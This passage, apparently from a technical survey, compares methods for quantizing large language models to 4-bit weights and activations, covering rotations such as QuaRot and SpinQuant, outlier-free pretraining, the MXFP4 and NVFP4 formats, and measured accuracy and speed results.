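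The input to the attention output projection needs two transforms. One works within each head and can be built into the value weights. The other mixes the heads and has to run for every token. QuaRot also rotates queries and keys after the model adds position information, so that the cache can store keys in 4 bits. These rotations cancel in the dot product of a query and a key.

Ashkboos and colleagues quantized weights, activations and cache to 4 bits, using GPTQ for the weights. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to 6.10 on Llama-2-7B and from 3.32 to 3.79 on Llama-2-70B, and average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by 4.2 points on the 7B model and 1.1 points on the 70B model. With round-to-nearest instead of GPTQ, the perplexities were 8.37 and 4.14, so careful weight rounding still matters after a rotation, particularly in the smaller model.

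SpinQuant uses the same layout but learns the two rotations that fold into the weights by gradient descent on the quantized model's loss. It keeps the other two as fixed Hadamard transforms. In the results Jokar collects, learning the rotations lowered W4A4 perplexity from 6.10 to 5.96 on Llama-2-7B and from 8.16 to 7.39 on Llama-3-8B.

### What a rotation leaves behind

Massive activations are sometimes too large for a rotation to handle. In a row of 4,096 channels, an outlier of 60 adds only 60/64 = 0.94 to the magnitude of each rotated value, which is tolerable if the other activations are around 1. But Sun, Chen and colleagues found an activation of 2,622 in Llama-2-7B, where the median was 0.2. After a rotation, every channel holds about 41 or −41, give or take 0.2. The 4-bit step is 5.9, so each value rounds to the top or bottom level and the information about the small activations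 is lost.

The crest factor of that rotated row is close to 1, so this is another case where the outlier measure looks good but the result is bad. The calculation also agrees with *DFRot*, a paper on improving rotations. Jokar reports its finding that a random Hadamard transform reduces rounding error greatly for ordinary tokens but only marginally for tokens with massive activations.

An outlier-free model should keep an advantage here, but there is also a remedy for models that are already trained. PrefixQuant puts a few outlier-prone tokens in front of every prompt and stores their keys and values in high precision. The massive activations then arise on those tokens instead of in the user's text. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.93 with PrefixQuant and rotations together, versus 6.19 with QuaRot in the same comparison.

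Rotations also leave differences between the channels' averages. According to Jokar, the developers of a method called BASE-Q attribute up to 85% of a layer's rounding error in Qwen2.5-3B to these differences once the model has been rotated. The layer can subtract a fixed vector m of channel averages before rounding and add its contribution back afterwards:

xWᵀ = (x − m)Wᵀ + mWᵀ

The last term is the same for every token, so it costs almost nothing.

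Some models remain hard to quantize to W4A4 even with learned rotations. On Llama-3-70B, W4A4 raised perplexity from 2.86 to 6.60 with QuaRot and 6.21 with SpinQuant. FlatQuant, which learns more general invertible transforms along with clipping limits, reached 3.77. Part of its advantage comes from the learned limits, which lowered its perplexity from 7.95 to 6.98 in a test on Llama-3-8B with round-to-nearest weights.

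### The outlier-free model after a rotation

Park and colleagues applied several of these methods to the two models they trained on a trillion tokens. The table gives WikiText-2 perplexity with 4-bit weights and activations. "Hadamard" means a Hadamard transform at the down-projection's input only.

| Method | Adam | Outlier-Safe Pre-Training | Difference in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 14,476 | 45.9 | 5.75 |
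| Round-to-nearest and Hadamard | 4,794 | 19.3 | 5.52 |
| GPTQ and Hadamard | 3,723 | 14.3 | 5.56 |
| QuaRot | 16.6 | 14.4 | 0.14 |
| SpinQuant | 14.9 | 13.7 | 0.09 |

The Adam model needs its residual stream rotated. It is unusable with GPTQ and a Hadamard transform at the down-projection, but QuaRot, which also rotates the residual stream, lowers its perplexity to 16.6. The outlier-free model doesn't need that rotation, since its perplexity is practically the same with QuaRot as with GPTQ and the single Hadamard transform.

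Outlier-Safe Pre-Training removes the need to rotate the residual stream, but this saves no computation at run time because QuaRot's residual-stream rotation adds none. QuaRot's transform at the down-projection does add computation, and the outlier-free model still benefits from it, with perplexity falling from 45.9 to 19.3.

Training without outliers still improves the result. The outlier-free model with GPTQ and one fixed Hadamard transform (14.3) slightly outperforms the Adam model with learned rotations (14.9). A developer who already plans to pretrain a model can get this improvement with about 2% more training time. If a model is already trained, rotating it takes far less compute than training a replacement.

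The remaining gap of 0.09–0.14 nats may not be entirely due to quantization. Park and colleagues don't report the 16-bit perplexities of the trillion-token models. Among the models trained on 100 billion tokens, the outlier-free one had a slightly lower perplexity before quantization, 11.2 against 11.4, a difference of about 0.02 nats. If the longer runs had a similar difference, most of the gap would remain after accounting for it.

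A rotated Adam model could still match or beat the outlier-free model on benchmark accuracy. Before quantization, the trillion-token Adam model scored 1.5 points higher, and the comparison after rotation covers only perplexity. In Liu's small Depth Registers experiment, rotation eliminated the benefit of the training change.

### MXFP4 and NVFP4

MXFP4 and NVFP4 both store each value as a 4-bit floating-point number with a sign and one of eight magnitudes:

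0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6

The levels of a 4-bit floating-point grid are close together near zero and further apart at larger magnitudes. A value rounds to zero if its magnitude is less than about 1/24 of the largest level, compared with 1/14 for 4-bit integers. The block-scaled 4-bit floating-point formats differ mainly in their scales.

| | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Values per scale | 32 | 16 |
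| Scale | Power of two, stored in 8 bits | 8-bit floating-point number, plus one 32-bit scale per tensor |
| Average bits per value | 4.25 | 4.5 |
| Other values an outlier can affect | 31 | 15 |

Small blocks don't protect the values that share a block with an outlier. Suppose the earlier group of seven small activations and an outlier of 60 is part of one NVFP4 block. The scale is 60/6 = 10, so anything below 2.5, including all seven small values, still rounds to zero. Small blocks help because the other blocks keep their own, finer scales. With six outlier channels in a row of 4,096, at most 90 ordinary values share a scale with an outlier in NVFP4, and at most 186 in MXFP4. With a single scale for the row, all 4,090 would.

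MXFP4 can also distort the outlier itself. Its standard rule sets the scale from the block's largest magnitude M:

scale = 2^(⌊log₂ M⌋ − 2)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. For M = 60, the scale is 2³ = 8, and 60/8 = 7.5 is above the top level of 6, so the outlier becomes 6 × 8 = 48, an error of 20%. For other maxima, the block never uses the top level. If M is 33, the scale is again 8 and the largest scaled value is only about 4.1.

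One correction is to multiply all inputs by ¾ before rounding and divide by ¾ afterwards. In the example, 60 becomes 45, which rounds to 48 and returns as 64, so the error falls to 7%. NVFP4 mostly avoids the problem because its scales aren't limited to powers of two. According to Jokar, NVIDIA needed about 36% more tokens to train an 8-billion-parameter model to the same loss in MXFP4 as in NVFP4.

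### When a rotation helps in these formats

A rotation is nearly essential for 4-bit integers with one scale per token but can be useless or harmful in block formats. The table, taken from results that Jokar reproduces for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at W4A4, gives average accuracy in percent on four benchmarks. The unquantized model scored 78.9. "Block Hadamard" means a separate transform for each block of values that shares a scale.

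| Method | NVFP4 | MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 74.7 | 69.3 |
| Round-to-nearest, block Hadamard | 74.1 | 70.5 |
| QuaRot | 74.1 | 62.9 |
| SpinQuant | 73.7 | 69.4 |
| SmoothQuant | 75.7 | 70.3 |
| GPTQ | 75.7 | 70.6 |
| GPTQ, block Hadamard | 75.8 | 73.7 |
| GPTQ, WUSH | 76.1 | 74.4 |

Rotations make little difference in NVFP4, where SmoothQuant, which fails with 4-bit integers, does better than QuaRot. In MXFP4, a rotation within each block helps, especially with GPTQ, but QuaRot's rotation across the whole row lowers accuracy by 6.4 points compared with plain rounding. WUSH, a transform computed from the statistics of both weights and activations, does best in both formats. The table comes from the WUSH paper, so it may somewhat overstate WUSH's lead. The paper also says that WUSH's improvements in NVFP4 are often within the variation between runs.

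Part of the reason is that the uneven floating-point grid already handles outliers better than the integer grid. Jokar rounded about 12,000 groups of 128 activations from TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, with an exact scale for each group. A Hadamard transform cut the noise from about 4.9% of the signal to 1.2% on the integer grid, and from 2.2% to 1.1% on the floating-point grid. Both grids end up with nearly the same noise, but the floating-point grid starts with less, so a rotation helps it less.

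A rotation can even increase the error on an ideal floating-point grid, where the rounding error of each value is proportional to the value itself. If every activation xᵢ has an independent relative error of typical size r, the expected squared error of its dot product with the weight row w is

r² · Σ xᵢ²wᵢ²

This sum is small when the channels with large activations have small weights. Jokar cites measurements that show this pattern in a value projection of Llama-3-8B. A rotation mixes the channels and destroys the pattern. On a layer of the same model, a random Hadamard transform reduced the error of 8-bit integer rounding by the equivalent of 1.6 bits but increased the error of 8-bit floating-point rounding by about 0.2 bits.

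MXFP4 falls between these cases. Its power-of-two scale makes a large block maximum harmful again, so a rotation within the block helps. It is unclear why a rotation across the whole row does so much harm, and Jokar treats the gap as unexplained. Massive activations may contribute. Without a rotation, the value of 2,622 would ruin the 31 other values in its MXFP4 block, but after a rotation across the row it would affect all 128 blocks. But the same would happen in NVFP4, where QuaRot loses only 0.6 points, so this can't be the main explanation.

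Park and colleagues don't report results in either format. The closest evidence on training changes is in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, which tests GatedNorm in NVFP4 but without an ordinary model for comparison.

Training can also make NVFP4 dot products more accurate without making individual values easier to round. Jokar describes a 2026 experiment with normalized architectures, which keep weights and residual vectors at a fixed length throughout training. Each value had essentially the same relative rounding error as in an ordinary model, but the products within each dot product reinforced one another slightly more, while their errors remained mostly unrelated. This improved the dot products' signal-to-noise ratio about fivefold, and NVFP4 training was stable without a Hadamard transform.

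### Weights, activations and both in Qwen3-32B

Chen and colleagues measured how much 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations each degrade a large model. They rounded Qwen3-32B to NVFP4 in three ways, without calibration or rotation, and calculated activation scales as the model ran. The table compares each version with the original on web text.

| | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
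| Increase in loss, nats | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.036 |
| KL divergence from the original | 0.044 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| Positions where the most likely token changed | 10.6% | 10.0% | 14.4% |

Here, rounding activations to 4 bits raises the loss no more than rounding weights to 4 bits does. Rounding both raises it by 0.036 nats, close to the 0.038-nat sum of the two separate increases. Perplexity rises by only 3.7% at W4A4, whereas W4A4 severely degraded the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model of Park and colleagues.

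Qwen3-32B probably has outliers, since Yao and colleagues found activations of around 10,000 in two other Qwen3 models. The small blocks probably explain much of the difference, though Qwen3-32B is also over twenty times larger and was trained differently. Even if 4-bit activations did no damage, the loss on this text would fall by only about 0.02 nats. Preventing outliers might also make the weight errors less harmful, but weight and activation errors together raise the loss by only 0.036 nats.

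These figures may understate the damage in harder cases. Chen and colleagues excluded the rare positions (less than 0.1% of the web text) where quantization greatly changed the size of the residual stream. With 4-bit weights alone, the loss rose by 0.040 nats on math problems, twice as much as on web text. They also ran benchmarks only for the model with 4-bit weights, so a small increase in perplexity could again hide a larger decline in factual recall or long calculations.

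### What developers release

Most of the 4-bit models that Jokar examined rely on keeping sensitive parts of the model in higher precision, and some on quantization-aware training:

- OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stores its expert weights in MXFP4. (Experts are alternative feed-forward networks, of which the model uses only a few for each token.) The attention layers, embeddings and output layer stay in higher precision, as does the router that chooses the experts.
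- Kimi K2 Thinking has 4-bit integer weights in its routed experts, with one scale for every 32 values. Moonshot AI used quantization-aware training to prepare them.
- DeepSeek's 4-bit release has experts in 4-bit floating point and most of its other parameters in 8-bit.
- Qwen3-32B-AWQ uses AWQ's channel scaling for its 4-bit weights.

Meta released two quantized versions of the same model, both with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations in the transformer blocks. One uses SpinQuant and GPTQ. The other uses no rotation but had further training with simulated rounding, which suggests that such training can replace rotation.

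Releases with 4-bit activations are less common in the survey, and their use of rotations depends on the format. NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-FP4 has both weights and activations in NVFP4, and its documentation doesn't mention rotation. DeepSeek uses rotation in a small component that selects which earlier tokens attention should read. It rotates that component's queries and keys before rounding them to 4 bits with a power-of-two scale for every 32 values, even though the component also had quantization-aware training. This matches the benchmark results, in which rotations helped with MXFP4's coarse scales but made little difference with NVFP4.

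### How much faster W4A4 runs

With QuaRot, an NVIDIA RTX 3090 processed prompts 1.97 to 2.16 times as fast as with 16-bit arithmetic for Llama-2-7B, and up to 3.33 times as fast for Llama-2-70B. Peak memory during decoding fell by a factor of at least 3.63. Ashkboos and colleagues measured a single transformer block because the whole model didn't fit on their GPUs with large batches. A complete model also spends time on its embeddings and output layer, so its speedup may be smaller.

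Other systems report gains of about 2 to 7.7 times, but the figures aren't comparable. The highest, from Atom, is the increase in tokens served within a fixed response time. QUIK's 3.4 times is for a whole 70-billion-parameter model, but with its down-projections in 8 bits. Panferov and colleagues measured a gain of 1.49 times for prompt processing, well below all of these.

The gain also depends on the GPU, because W4A4 speeds up arithmetic only if the chip has fast circuits for the chosen 4-bit format. Without them, the GPU has to convert the numbers to a wider format before multiplying. It also still spends time rounding the activations, so W4A4 could be slower than weight-only quantization.

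Outlier-free training could save some of the time that rotations take. FlatQuant reports a 0.26× slowdown from the three transforms that QuaRot applies as the model runs, and a 0.07× slowdown from its own five, which are combined into faster GPU programs. Jokar estimates that FlatQuant's transforms take less than a tenth of total running time. An outlier-free model would save only part of that time, because it still needs the transform at the down-projection for its best W4A4 results.
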